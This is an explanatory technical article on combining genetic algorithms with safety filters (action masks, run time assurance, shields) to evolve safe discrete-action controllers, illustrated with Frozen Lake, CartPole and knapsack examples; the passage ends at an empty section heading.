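# Using genetic algorithms to learn safe controllers with discrete actions

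## The problem, genetic algorithms and safety filters

A genetic algorithm is a search method that keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, and makes new candidates by recombining the better ones and altering the results at random. It can be used to find a controller, a function that takes in the state of a system and picks the next action. The controller here is usually a small neural network. A safety filter sits between the controller and the system and blocks or replaces actions that would lead to a dangerous state. Robinette, Hamilton and Johnson (2023) combined a genetic algorithm with a safety filter in *Self-Preserving Genetic Algorithms for Safe Learning in Discrete Action Spaces* and named the result the Self-Preserving Genetic Algorithm (SPGA). That study, on small simulated tasks, is the only direct evidence for the combination, so much of the case for or against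 it has to come from related work.

### A grid with holes

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a controller improves through trial and feedback. The Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake*, a standard practice environment, is small enough to show all of it. The player has to cross this map from the start (S) to the goal (G), over ice (F) and around holes (H):

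```
S F F F
F H F H
F F F H
H F F G
```

The state is the cell where the player stands, numbered 0 to 15 from the top left. At each step the controller picks one of four actions (left, down, right, up). These actions are discrete because there are finitely many of them, unlike a steering angle, which can vary continuously. Each step gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. An episode is one run from the start until the player reaches the goal, falls into a hole or uses up 100 steps. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, so on this map it can only be 1 or 0. Many definitions of the return discount later rewards. With a factor of 0.9 per step, a goal reached on the sixth move would count for 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

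In reinforcement learning, a controller is usually called a "policy". *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the aim as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. The word "expected" matters because the ice is slippery by default, so a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise goes to one side or the other. With slipping switched off, the sequence down, down, right, down, right, right reaches the goal.

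The return does not distinguish safe controllers from unsafe ones. A controller that walks into the hole at cell 5 on its second move gets a return of 0, and so does one that moves back and forth between two cells of solid ice for 100 steps. A controller can also collect full reward for balancing a pole on a cart while running the cart outside the stretch of track that its designers allowed. Safety therefore needs its own definition, and Robinette and colleagues use a true-or-false test on the state. For the grid, a state is safe if its cell is not a hole.

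Giving the holes a negative reward, say −1, pushes the search away from them, but the player receives this penalty only after falling in. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review of safety filters, adds that a penalty doesn't guarantee safety after learning either, because a controller that always takes what it has learned to be the best action may still take an unsafe one.

It also matters when the falls happen. A search might end with the faultless six-move route after thousands of trial controllers have fallen through the ice. Those falls are harmless in a simulator, but training on a real machine can be dangerous. Robinette and colleagues mention the risks of damaging millions of dollars of hardware and injuring people working nearby. Safety during training is also separate from the safety of the finished controller, and neither guarantees the other. A controller trained behind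 a filter may never have been penalized for a bad choice, so it could be unsafe once somebody removes the filter.

### The genetic algorithm loop

Robinette and colleagues explain the loop on arrays of ten numbers between 0 and 1. The fitness of an array, meaning the score that decides who reproduces, is just the sum of its numbers, so the best possible array is ten 1s. The algorithm begins with a population of *n* random arrays. Here are two of them, with their sums:

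```
parent 1   .2 .4 .1 .6 .7 .3 .5 .4 .8 .9    fitness 4.9
parent 2   .7 .2 .2 .3 .9 .5 .1 .6 .7 .3    fitness 4.5
```

The algorithm then chooses parents by tournament selection. It draws two individuals at random, makes the higher scorer a parent, and repeats this until it has 2*n* parents, enough for *n* children. If every tournament draws two different individuals, the best in the population fills about four of the 2*n* parent slots on average, one in the middle fills about two, and the worst fills none. These averages depend only on how the individuals rank, not on how far apart their scores are.

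Crossover then combines two parents. In the two-point version the algorithm picks two cut points at random, and the child takes the outer pieces from parent 1 and the middle piece from parent 2. Mutation follows, and replaces each number with a random one at some fixed rate, 20% in this example:

```
child      .2 .4 .1|.3 .9 .5 .1 .6|.8 .9    fitness 4.8
mutated    .2 .7 .1 .3 .9 .4 .1 .6 .8 .9    fitness 5.0
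```

Before mutation, the child is slightly worse than parent 1. Mutation happens to raise its second number and lower its sixth, and the result beats both parents. These changes are random, and a different draw would have made the child worse, in which case it would probably have lost its tournaments in the next round. Robinette and colleagues call the method an "educated guess-and-check" strategy, which seems about right.

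In the last step, replacement, the *n* children become the new population. The loop repeats until it has run a set number of generations or met some stopping rule, and the highest scorer at the end is the answer. Because the children replace the whole population, a very good array can be lost from one generation to the next. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan et al., 2017) guards against this by copying the best individual over unchanged, which is called elitism. Its algorithm also differs in drawing parents only from the top scorers, adding a little random noise to every number, and leaving out crossover.

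A genetic algorithm can evolve a controller instead of a sum if the array holds the weights of a neural network. For example, a network for the grid could have sixteen inputs, one per cell (1 for the player's cell, 0 for the rest), each connected directly to four outputs, one per action. The controller picks the action with the largest output. This network has 16 × 4 = 64 weights, so each individual is an array of 64 numbers rather than the ten used above. To compute an individual's fitness, we put its weights into the network, run an episode and record the return. Bigger networks only make the array longer, and Such and colleagues evolved networks with more than four million weights.

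On slippery ice, a poor controller can get lucky in a single episode, so its fitness is partly noise. Such et al. deal with noisy fitness by running each of the ten best individuals for 30 more episodes before deciding which one to keep.

### Where PPO differs

The competing method in the SPGA study is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO trains one controller rather than a population, and that controller assigns a probability to each action instead of making a fixed choice. A second network, the critic, estimates the return to expect from each state. PPO runs the controller for a while and records every step. It then adjusts the weights to make an action more probable in a given state if it turned out better than the critic's estimate, and less probable if it turned out worse. The direction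 of the adjustment is a gradient, which PPO estimates from the recorded steps and which shows how to change all the weights slightly to raise the return fastest. PPO then collects new experience and repeats the process.

An estimate from limited experience can be badly off, so PPO limits the incentive to change the controller in one update. Schulman and colleagues suggest a setting of 0.2. With that setting, if an action that had probability 0.25 turned out well, raising its probability past 0.30 in the same update doesn't improve the objective any further. On seven simulated robot tasks, they measured an average score of 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 with no limit of any kind, on a scale where a random controller scores 0 and the best result scores 1. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the same limited objective as background for its own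 method.

PPO therefore gets more information than the genetic algorithm from the same episode. After a successful six-move crossing, PPO has six choices to adjust, each in its own state, while the genetic algorithm has a single number, which it uses only to rank that controller against others. This is often wasteful. Zheng, Cheng and Tan (2025) write in *EvoRL* that evolutionary methods need many episodes and typically end up performing worse than the best gradient-based methods.

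They also list the advantages of this crude signal. Ranking whole controllers requires no discount factor and no way of assigning credit to individual steps, so a reward that arrives only at the end of an episode is less of a problem. *EVOL* (2026), on recommending learning paths to students, makes the same point about sparse rewards. But if every controller in the population returns 0 in the grid, every tournament is a tie and selection cannot favor any of them. Evolution has no advantage until at least one controller reaches the goal by chance.

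Another common claim, made in *Robust Dynamic Material Handling via Adaptive Constrained Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is that evolution suits cases where no gradient exists. This is true, but it covers fewer cases than it seems to, because PPO needs a gradient through the controller, not through the environment. PPO can therefore handle a lake with abrupt holes, but would have trouble with a network whose weights can only be 0 or 1.

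### Masks and backup controllers

An action mask is a list of 0s and 1s, one per action, which the filter applies before the controller chooses. For example, suppose there is no slipping and the player is in cell 4, directly below the start, with the hole at cell 5 to the right. In the order left, down, right, up, the mask is 1, 1, 0, 1. The controller can no longer choose right and picks from the other three actions according to its own weights.

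In run time assurance, a monitor checks each action after the learned controller chooses it. The monitor lets harmless actions through and replaces unsafe ones with a backup controller's action. For example, if the learned controller chooses to move right and the monitor predicts that the next cell is a hole, the monitor sends the backup controller's action to the environment instead, perhaps a move down.

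Both filters prevent this fall. The learned controller still chooses every action when a mask is used, whereas a backup controller chooses some of the actions in its place. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that replacing actions in this way can obscure which action led to a reward, and recommends crediting the reward to the action that the environment received. A genetic algorithm avoids this problem because it doesn't credit rewards to single actions. However, an individual's return includes whatever the backup contributed, so a poor controller with a good backup may look fit.

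Both filters also depend on knowing how the environment responds to each action. When slipping is turned back on, a player at cell 4 who chooses down or up slips to the right, into the hole, a third of the time. Only left is safe, because its sideways slips go up and down, so the correct mask becomes 1, 0, 0, 0. A filter built for ice without slipping would still allow down and up, and the player could fall into the hole. Determining how far ahead a filter has to look, and what it can then guarantee, requires a formal treatment.

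### Why join filters to evolution

Robinette and colleagues combine genetic algorithms with safety filters because they believe a filtered genetic algorithm should find good controllers faster than a filtered PPO. They argue that filters close off much of the state space, which makes exploration harder for reinforcement learning, where it was already a weak point. Genetic algorithms explore widely because selection, crossover and mutation all involve chance. The claim that they will be faster is best read as a hypothesis.

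The second part has a plausible explanation. PPO gathers experience with a single controller, mostly in states it already reaches, whereas a genetic algorithm's population starts at scattered points in the search space. Such and colleagues also suggest that a mutated network explores more consistently, since all its actions in an episode come from the same altered weights. For instance, it might move down in every state, while a controller that randomizes each step separately would keep changing direction. *Evolutionary Policy Optimization* (2025) relies on a similar idea, using evolution to explore and policy gradients to refine the controllers.

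But a genetic algorithm doesn't always search broadly, because selecting on reward narrows the population, sometimes around the wrong behavior. Such and colleagues built a maze in which heading straight for the goal leads into a dead end, and their genetic algorithm got stuck there when reward was its only fitness measure. It solved the maze only when they ignored reward and scored individuals on how new their behavior was.

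The first part also has exceptions. In a demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone has to deliver a package on a grid while a second drone tries to hit it. PPO with a mask never broke the safety condition. It also learned in a fraction of the time that unmasked PPO needed, because the mask handled the hardest part of the task. In a second grid, with wind, masks that tolerated a small risk of collision led to faster learning and higher reward than either no mask or a mask that tolerated no risk. A restrictive filter can still hinder exploration, as the review also says, but whether it does seems to depend on the task and the filter.

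The hypothesis predicts that adding the filter hurts PPO more than it hurts evolution. Testing this requires running both methods with and without the filter, on comparable numbers of episodes. The comparison should also include random search, because if random search can solve the task, a genetic algorithm could win without exploring especially well. Across 13 Atari games, Such and colleagues found that drawing random networks and keeping the best beat two established gradient-based methods, DQN on three games and A3C on six.

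## What a safety filter can guarantee for an evolved controller

Mutation can make a safe controller unsafe in a single generation, so a parent's safe behavior in past trials is weak evidence that its offspring will be safe. To make every trial in an evolutionary search safe, we have to rely on the filter. Its guarantees depend on what it checks and how well its model matches the real system.

### The two filters as formulas

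Robinette and colleagues apply a mask by taking the logarithm of each entry and adding it to the controller's score for that action. Since log 1 is 0 and log 0 is −∞, safe actions keep their scores and unsafe ones drop to minus infinity. Here is a case with three actions, the first of them unsafe:

```
                        action 1   action 2   action 3
score                      2.0        1.0        0.5
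probability, unmasked      0.63       0.23       0.14
mask                        0          1          1
log of mask                −∞          0          0
masked score               −∞         1.0        0.5
probability, masked         0         0.62       0.38
```

The probabilities come from the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. A controller that samples from the last row never draws action 1, and one that picks the highest-scoring action picks action 2. The mask doesn't change the ratio of the remaining actions' probabilities, so action 2 is still 1.65 times as likely as action 3.

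*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) writes the same operation as a multiplication. Each probability is multiplied by its mask entry, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. If the mask contains only zeros, every score is −∞ and the formula gives no valid action, so the paper has a default controller act instead.

For run time assurance, Robinette and colleagues use a design called the simplex architecture, which comes down to one rule:

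```
action sent = learned controller's action   if the predicted next state is safe
              backup controller's action    otherwise
```

The rule tests only the learned controller's action, so someone has to establish separately that the backup is safe in the states where it takes over.

### Why the training method doesn't matter

Suppose we can find a set of safe states, R, such that in every state of R at least one action is certain to keep the system in R. These states are recoverable, meaning that from each of them some sequence of actions keeps the system safe from then on. If the system starts in R and the filter passes only actions that are certain to keep it there, the system stays in R after every action and so never reaches an unsafe state.

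This argument doesn't depend on how the learned controller behaves. Bastani (2019) proves a theorem of this form in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, with no assumptions about the learned controller, which can be any neural network. The guarantee therefore covers every network in the evolutionary run, from the random first generation to the eventual winner. It also doesn't weaken as the number of trials grows, because the chance of a safety failure in each trial is zero.

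The argument requires that the system start in R, that every state in R have an action that keeps the system in R, and that the model correctly predict where each action leads. The filter also needs the current state as input. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) assume that both controllers observe the full state, and warn that reconstructing it from partial observations is error-prone.

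The model is usually the weakest of these. In the proof given in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), the system can violate the safety condition only after it has done something that the model rules out. The model can leave out everything irrelevant to safety, as long as it includes every behavior that the real system might show. An error in the model could matter more in an evolutionary search than elsewhere. All the candidates act behind the same filter, so the error may let any of them take the same unsafe actions. If those actions earn reward, selection will favor the candidates that take them.

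The guarantee also ends when somebody removes the filter. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that even penalizing unsafe choices during training, as SPGA does, doesn't ensure that the finished controller is safe without the filter.

### Looking one step ahead

The simplex rule above tests whether the next state is safe, which is weaker than testing whether it is recoverable. Shperberg and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chain of states in which every action leads to the next state and the last state is unsafe. A one-step check detects no problem until the second-to-last state, but the unsafe state is unavoidable once the controller enters the chain.

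Machines that need room to stop have many such chains. Phan and colleagues give the example of a rover whose backup controller brakes as hard as it can. The rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop from speed v with maximum deceleration a. At 4 m/s and a deceleration of 2 m/s², that is 4 meters. If the filter acts every tenth of a second, the rover covers 0.4 meters per step, so a one-step check would first reject an action when the obstacle was less than 0.4 meters away.

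Restrictions on the actions can have the same effect. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a 100-liter water tank with an inflow of up to 2 liters per second when the valve is open and an outflow of 0 to 1 liter per second. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. If it opens at 97 liters, the tank cannot overflow in the first second, but the valve must stay open for two more, and the level could reach 103. Their filter forbids opening the valve above 93 liters, since three seconds of inflow could raise the level from 93 to 99. It also forces the valve open when the tank is nearly empty, until the level is back to 4 liters.

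CartPole, the pole-balancing task in the SPGA study, is a more awkward case. The controller pushes a cart left or right, and the safety condition limits only the cart's position. Suppose the simulator uses the explicit Euler method, the simplest way to advance a physical system by a short time τ:

```
next position = position + τ × velocity
next velocity = velocity + τ × acceleration
```

The action determines the acceleration, which doesn't appear in the first line. The next position is therefore the same whether the controller pushes left or right, so a one-step check on position gives the same result for both actions.

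In an example that ignores the pole, the limit is 1.5 meters, the time step is 0.02 seconds, the cart is moving right at 1 meter per second, and each push changes its velocity by 10 meters per second squared. At 1.47 meters, both actions lead to 1.49, so the filter allows both. But the cart can no longer avoid crossing the limit, because even if the controller pushes left immediately, the cart reaches 1.506 meters one step later. At 1.49 meters, both actions lead outside the limit, so the mask is all zeros. The simplex rule then switches to the backup, which can't change the next position either. The cart first crosses the limit at the same time as it would without a filter, although the backup may bring it back sooner.

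Stopping from this speed takes 6 centimeters, so the filter would have to begin braking at 1.44 meters. If the simulator updated the velocity first and used the new velocity to compute the position, the action would change the next position by only 4 millimeters in either direction, far too little to replace braking in time.

The pole makes it harder to stop the cart before the limit. Braking hard tips the pole forward, and the episode ends if it leans too far. To slow down without dropping the pole, the controller first has to push the cart further toward the limit so that the pole leans back, which takes extra room. A filter that protects only the position could keep the cart within bounds and let the pole fall. This is safe by the study's definition but reduces the reward.

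Some filters for CartPole may still work. Robinette and colleagues build their masks from the user's knowledge of the environment, so a user could block one direction well before the limit. They also present the simplex rule as one possible implementation. But a one-step position check would guarantee nothing if the simulator uses explicit Euler.

In other tasks, checking one step ahead is enough. On the frozen lake without slipping, every patch of ice has at least one move that doesn't lead into a hole, so a player who checks each move can avoid every hole. One step is also enough in the study's packing task, in which the controller adds items to a knapsack up to a weight limit, because an item's weight counts as soon as the controller adds it. The only problem is that the mask will be all zeros if nothing more fits and the episode doesn't end there.

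### Filters that preserve recoverability

Alshiekh and colleagues find the recoverable states by treating safety as a game. The environment chooses what happens next from what the model permits, and the controller chooses the actions. The controller wins if the system never enters an unsafe state. The winning region is the set of states from which the controller can win whatever the environment does. Their filter, called a shield, allows only actions that are certain to keep the system inside this region. It can either mask unsafe actions or replace them when the controller chooses them. Every winning state has at least one allowed action by construction, so the mask is never all zeros.

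One way to compute the region is to start with all the safe states, delete any state in which every action might lead out of the set, and repeat until nothing changes. The slippery lake is small enough to do this by hand:

```
 0  1  2  3        S F F F
 4  5  6  7        F H F H
 8  9 10 11        F F F H
12 13 14 15        H F F G
```

Cell 6 is removed first because it has holes on both sides and every move from it might end in one of them. In cell 10, moving left is the only action that can't lead directly into a hole, but the player may slip up into cell 6, so cell 10 is removed too. Cell 9 is removed next because its only candidate move may slip the player into cell 10. Cells 8 and 13 are then removed, followed by cells 4 and 14. Only the goal and the top row remain, and the only action allowed in the top row is up, into the wall.

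The mask 1, 0, 0, 0 for cell 4 on slippery ice is correct for the next step but doesn't make cell 4 recoverable. A player who obeys such one-step masks can slip from cell 4 to 8, 9, 10 and finally 6, where no safe action exists. The shield guarantees that this won't happen, but it also makes the task impossible, because the player just moves along the top row until the episode times out. Every controller then gets a return of 0, so selection has no basis for preferring one to another.

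For larger systems, computing the region in advance can be too expensive, because the number of states to check can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Bastani's alternative, model predictive shielding, checks recoverability during the run and only for the state at hand. It needs known, deterministic dynamics and a backup controller with a set of states in which that backup is proven to stay safe forever. At each step the filter does the following:

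1. It predicts the state to which the learned controller's action would lead.
2. From there, it simulates the backup controller for up to N steps.
3. If the simulated system reaches the proven set without becoming unsafe on the way, the filter passes the learned action. Otherwise it uses the backup's.

This rule keeps the system recoverable in both cases. If the filter passes the learned action, it has just confirmed that the backup can rescue the system from the next state. If it rejects the action, the backup could already rescue the system from the current state, and the backup's action is the first step of that rescue. The simulation takes time proportional to N, and the filter can safely use the backup's action if time runs out.

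Bastani tested the method on a cart-pole with continuous acceleration instead of two fixed pushes. The pole's angle was limited, but the cart's position was not. The controller learned to move the cart to the right in training episodes of 200 steps. Without the shield, it still moved the cart far over 1,000 steps, but it was almost never in a safe state. With the shield and N = 100, every visited state was safe in both settings. A version that allowed no recovery steps was just as safe but barely moved, since it could never leave the proven set. The proof requires polynomial dynamics, which a cart-pole doesn't have. Bastani used a close approximation, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the perfect safety measured in this experiment.

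The learned controller's freedom depends on the choice of backup controller. Phan and colleagues define the recoverable region for a particular backup as the largest set of safe states that the system never leaves while that backup is in control. If a rover's backup can only brake, a state where it is too late to stop is unrecoverable, even if the rover could have steered around the obstacle. This restriction results from not solving the whole game, and a better backup reduces it.

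In the traditional simplex architecture, the backup stays in control forever once it has taken over, which would severely handicap a candidate that made one bad choice early on. Phan and colleagues instead return control when a simulation predicts no further takeover for some number of steps, or when the state is far enough from the switching boundary. Either condition prevents rapid switching back and forth, and the choice between them doesn't affect safety.

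Discrete actions make some of this easier. With two or four actions, a filter can run the recoverability check on each one and mask out those that fail. As long as the current state is recoverable, the backup's own action passes, so the mask always allows at least one action. Bastani's construction starts from states where the system can rest, but in CartPole the controller has to push left or right at every step, so the cart can't stand still with the pole upright. A backup for the discrete version would need a small region in which it can rock the cart back and forth indefinitely, and someone would have to prove that it can keep the system in that region.

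### When only a probability bound holds

If guaranteeing safety makes the task impossible, as it does on slippery ice, the remaining option is to accept some probability of failure. "Safe" then needs a careful definition, because limiting the risk of each decision is different from limiting the risk of a whole episode.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a software library that builds per-decision shields. For each action in each state, it computes the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the controller takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows only actions for which this risk is at or below a threshold. If no action qualifies, it allows those with the lowest risk.

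With a threshold of 5% on the slippery lake, the mask allows moving down in the start cell, which carries a risk of 1.2%, and moving left in cell 4, which carries a risk of 3.6%. In cell 8, even the best move carries a risk of 7.1%, so the fallback admits that move despite the threshold. The mask leaves a real choice only in the start cell and cell 6. If it has unlimited steps, a controller that chooses down in the start cell reaches the goal with probability 14/17, or about 82%, and falls into a hole the other 18% of the time.

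A 5% threshold can therefore allow an 18% risk. Each calculation assumes the controller will be as cautious as possible from then on, which on this map means returning to the top row and staying there. Instead, the controller takes the same risk whenever it gets back to the start. The fallback adds to the risk by letting the player continue through states where no action meets the threshold.

When a filter is this strong, a good result is little evidence that the search worked. In the example, three of the four possible choices in the start cell lead to the same 82%, and the choice in cell 6 makes no difference. Most random controllers would do as well as the best evolved one, because the mask has already solved the task.

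Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, put the limit on the whole episode instead. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of a system in which each action leads to the next state with certain probabilities.) They call a shield safe if every controller stays within the limit when it acts behind the shield. Ideally the shield would also be maximally permissive, meaning it never interferes with a controller that stays within the limit on its own. A shield can have both properties when the limit is zero, but they prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a system in which no shield has both.

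The proof uses a very small example. Suppose a coin toss sends the controller to one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a fatal one, and the limit on the probability of death is 50%. A controller that takes the fatal door in only one room is within the limit, but one that takes it in both always dies. When a controller selects the fatal door after heads, the shield has no information about what it would have done after tails. Blocking the door therefore interferes with an acceptable controller, while allowing the fatal door in both rooms lets through the one that always dies.

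Heck and colleagues therefore settle for shields that are safe but would become unsafe if they allowed any other controller. In the example, one such shield allows the fatal door only after heads and another only after tails. To build one, they start from the zero-risk shield and add choices from recorded episodes, keeping each addition only if the worst controller the shield would then allow is still within the limit. They can also add choices during use, but only between episodes, because updating the shield during an episode can break the guarantee. This would suit a genetic algorithm, which tests its candidates in whole episodes.

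In one test, a controller trained only for reward flew a delivery drone and reached a bad state 24% of the time without a shield. With the risk limit set at 20%, the zero-risk shield allowed 21% of the controller's choices. The shield built from recorded episodes allowed 66%, and the resulting risk was exactly 20%. A controller that pursues reward may well take all the risk it is allowed, and selection on reward would push a population in the same direction.

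A common kind of shield judges each decision by how much it adds to the risk. When tested on a power-management task with a 1% risk limit, it blocked nothing and left the risk at 48%.

All of these methods assume that the probabilities are known. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates a range for each probability from samples, and its shield keeps the risk within the limit for the worst values in those ranges. The ranges can be wide. If an action has never led into a hole in 100 tries, the paper's 95% interval still allows a probability of up to 3.6%. After only 10 such tries, it allows up to 31%. A guarantee that covers every transition at once requires even wider intervals.

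Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield is safe and, under some conditions, that it loses essentially no reward compared with the best safe controller. This is consistent with the theorem of Heck and colleagues because the two shields receive different information. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues require the controller to divide its remaining risk among the possible next states before observing which one occurs. In the two-room example, it would have to divide its risk between heads and tails before the toss, possibly assigning all of it to one. The shield can then enforce that division. An evolved network would need either extra outputs to divide the risk or a fixed rule that does so.

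In the experiments, shields built on single estimated values often missed the required safety level at small to moderate sample sizes, while the robust shields, built on ranges of values, met it. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, averaged over three random seeds, so these measurements are coarse. With too few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no robust shield could meet the required level. The experiments sampled every action in every state between 10 and 20,000 times in a simulator. Doing this on a real machine would mean trying the dangerous actions too, unless the data already existed.

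The risk limit in such a guarantee applies to each episode, so the expected number of failures can grow as the search runs more episodes. With a limit of 1%, 10,000 trial episodes could include 100 unsafe ones on average. The 95% confidence level applies to the model, which all the candidates share. If the true probabilities lie within the model's estimated ranges, the limit holds for every candidate, so testing more of them doesn't lower the confidence. Otherwise, the limit may fail for any number of candidates, and the proof doesn't bound how far their risk could exceed it.

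## How the Self-Preserving Genetic Algorithm works

Whenever the safety filter triggers in SPGA, it changes what happens in the episode and reduces the candidate's reward. Robinette and colleagues expected this penalty to make safer controllers more likely to survive selection, hence the name "self-preserving".

### The algorithm

With the study's settings, the whole method fits in a few lines:

```
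population = 30 networks with random weights
repeat for at most 500 generations:
    for each network:
        run one episode behind the filter
        fitness = total reward, including penalties
    repeat 30 times:
        parent 1 = fitter of two random networks
        parent 2 = fitter of two random networks
        child = parent 1, but with the hidden nodes
                between two random cuts from parent 2
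        give each weight of the child a 20% chance
                of changing to a random value
    population = the 30 children
    stop if the best fitness, averaged over the last
                30 generations, equals the solved score
run every network for one more episode
return the one with the highest total reward
```

Every network has one hidden layer of 16 nodes, and only the numbers of inputs and outputs depend on the task. Robinette and colleagues didn't tune these settings because their first choices worked well in all the experiments. A full run takes 15,000 training episodes. If the stopping rule waits for 30 complete generations, the shortest run takes 900 episodes.

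The solved score is the highest return possible in a task. In CartPole it is 200, one point for each of 200 steps. No fitness can exceed 200, so the 30-generation average reaches 200 only if each of those generations contains a candidate that earns a perfect score and avoids every penalty.

The paper doesn't give the range of the random weights, the size of the penalties or the backup controller for CartPole. Anyone reimplementing the method could look for them in the code Robinette and colleagues released. One sentence about mutation could mean that a fifth of the children each get a single new weight. But in the paper's general description, a 20% rate means each number has a 20% chance of changing, which supports the version above.

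### One generation in CartPole

A CartPole network has four inputs: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and rate of rotation. Its two outputs are scores for pushing left and right. There are 4 × 16 = 64 weights into the hidden layer and 16 × 2 = 32 out of it, so an individual is an array of 96 numbers. Biases (constants added at each node) would bring this to 114, but the paper doesn't mention any.

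As an example with invented numbers, suppose the cart has to stay within 1 meter of the center, and the filter blocks outward pushes once the cart is more than 0.8 meters out. Candidate A's cart is 0.85 meters right of center, with the pole leaning right. The candidate gives left a score of 0.2 and right a score of 0.9, since a push to the right would bring the cart back under the pole. With masking, the score for right drops to minus infinity, so the controller pushes left. With run time assurance (RTA), the monitor rejects the push to the right and the backup controller pushes left.

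The cart gets the same push in both cases. When only one of two actions is acceptable, a mask and a sensible backup do the same thing, so the two versions of SPGA differ here only in what they charge the candidate:

```
RTA:      fitness = total reward
                    − c × steps on which the backup took over
masking:  fitness = total reward
                    − c × steps on which the mask contained a 0
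```

With RTA, a candidate pays for choosing an unsafe action. With masking, it pays for being in a state where some action is unsafe, whatever it would have chosen. Here are three candidates with a penalty of c = 1:

```
                                      A      B      C
steps before the episode ended       200    180    200
steps with a 0 in the mask            30      0     30
steps on which the network
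  preferred the blocked push          12      0      0

fitness without penalties            200    180    200
fitness with RTA                     188    180    200
fitness with masking                 170    180    170
```

A and C both balance the pole to the end, and both spend 30 steps near the edge. There, C always outputs the action that turns back, while A sometimes outputs the one that keeps going. B stays near the middle but drops the pole after 180 steps. With RTA, A beats B in a tournament and C beats both. With masking, B beats the other two, and A and C tie.

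Suppose the filter is a mask, B becomes parent 1, and C becomes parent 2 after winning a tie with A. If the cuts fall after hidden nodes 5 and 11, the child gets nodes 6 to 11 from C and the other ten from B. The paper doesn't specify whether a node's outgoing weights travel with its incoming ones. Keeping them together makes sense because a node's contribution depends on both. If they stay together, each node carries six weights, so the child gets 36 weights from C and 60 from B. With random cuts, parent 2 supplies about a third of the network on average.

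Crossover can produce a bad child from two good parents because the order of the hidden nodes is arbitrary. If parent B uses node 3 for some function and parent C uses node 9 for the same function, the child may end up with two nodes for that function or none.

Mutation then replaces about 19 of the 96 weights. Here is what it might do to one of the nodes from C:

```
                   weights in                        weights out
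                   position velocity angle rotation  left  right
before mutation       .3      −.2      .8     .5     −.4     .7
after mutation        .3      −.2     −.6     .5     −.4     .7
```

Before the mutation, a pole leaning right raised this node's output, which raised the score for pushing right and lowered the score for pushing left. This helped balance the pole. With one new weight, a pole leaning right lowers the node's output instead. The chance that none of a node's six weights mutates is 0.8⁶, or 26%, so only about four of the child's sixteen nodes stay unchanged.

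### Paying for being near danger

The masking penalty counts the steps taken close to danger, and in some tasks every good solution has many such steps. On the 4×4 frozen lake without slipping, both moves out of the start cell lead to a cell next to a hole. The route down the left side incurs the penalty on four of its six moves. The route along the top passes between two holes but incurs the penalty on only three moves, because a mask with two 0s adds the same penalty as a mask with one.

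A player who spends the whole episode walking into the wall at the start incurs no penalty and gets a return of 0. Crossing by the route with the lowest total penalty gives a return of 1 − 3c. If c is larger than one third, selection favors staying at the start over reaching the goal. Even with a smaller penalty, no crossing can reach the solved score of 1, so a masked run on this map would always last the full 500 generations.

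The knapsack task has a similar problem. Heavier items stop fitting as the knapsack fills, so masks with a 0 are common near the end of a good packing, and the penalty then falls on candidates that are doing well.

Robinette and colleagues chose the penalties for each environment separately with a simple grid search, and used the same reward function for PPO. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) shows how much the size of a penalty can matter. Huang and Ontañón used PPO to train workers to harvest resources in a small strategy game, with a penalty for each impossible command. On the smallest map, a penalty of 0.01 led to the full score of 40. With a penalty of 1, the controller stopped giving impossible commands but harvested nothing. PPO uses gradients, but a genetic algorithm could also settle on inactivity if that has the highest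 fitness.

In the knapsack task, the two filters differ in how they select actions as well as in the penalties they apply. With masking, a candidate whose top-ranked item doesn't fit can still choose among the items that do. With RTA, the backup adds a random item that fits. Robinette and colleagues suggest that this randomness may be why neither SPGA nor PPO found the best packing with RTA in the 50-item version.

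### What selection can and cannot teach

Without penalties, A and C would both score 200, so selection would not remove A's preference for the blocked push. The masking penalty doesn't help with this, because A and C still tie at 170. It usefully trains the population to stay away from the edge, but it can't train a candidate in what to do there. The RTA penalty can, because it separates A's and C's scores by 12 points.

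How much this matters after the filter is removed depends on the network. In CartPole, the same 96 weights determine the action in every state, so a controller that has learned to turn back at 0.7 meters may well turn back at 0.85 too. The 64-weight network for the frozen lake instead has a separate weight for each move in each cell. If a mask always blocks a move in some cell, the weight for that move has no effect, and mutation keeps replacing it with random values.

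Suppose such a network has evolved with a mask to cross by the top route. In the second and fifth cells of the route, one of the four moves leads into a hole. Selection has only affected the order of the other three, so this move scores highest with probability ¼. In the fourth cell, two moves lead into holes, so one of them scores highest with probability ½. The controller never failed with the mask, but without it the probability of getting across is ¾ × ½ × ¾, or about 28%.

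*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on robots that improve themselves, recommends logging proposed and executed actions separately for run time assurance (RTA) in general, because frequent corrections can hide an unsafe controller. SPGA with masking could also track both actions with almost no extra computation. The network computes its raw scores before the mask applies, so the program could check whether the highest score belongs to a blocked action and apply the penalty only then. A would then be penalized for 12 steps and C for none, as with RTA.

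### Does masking train the network?

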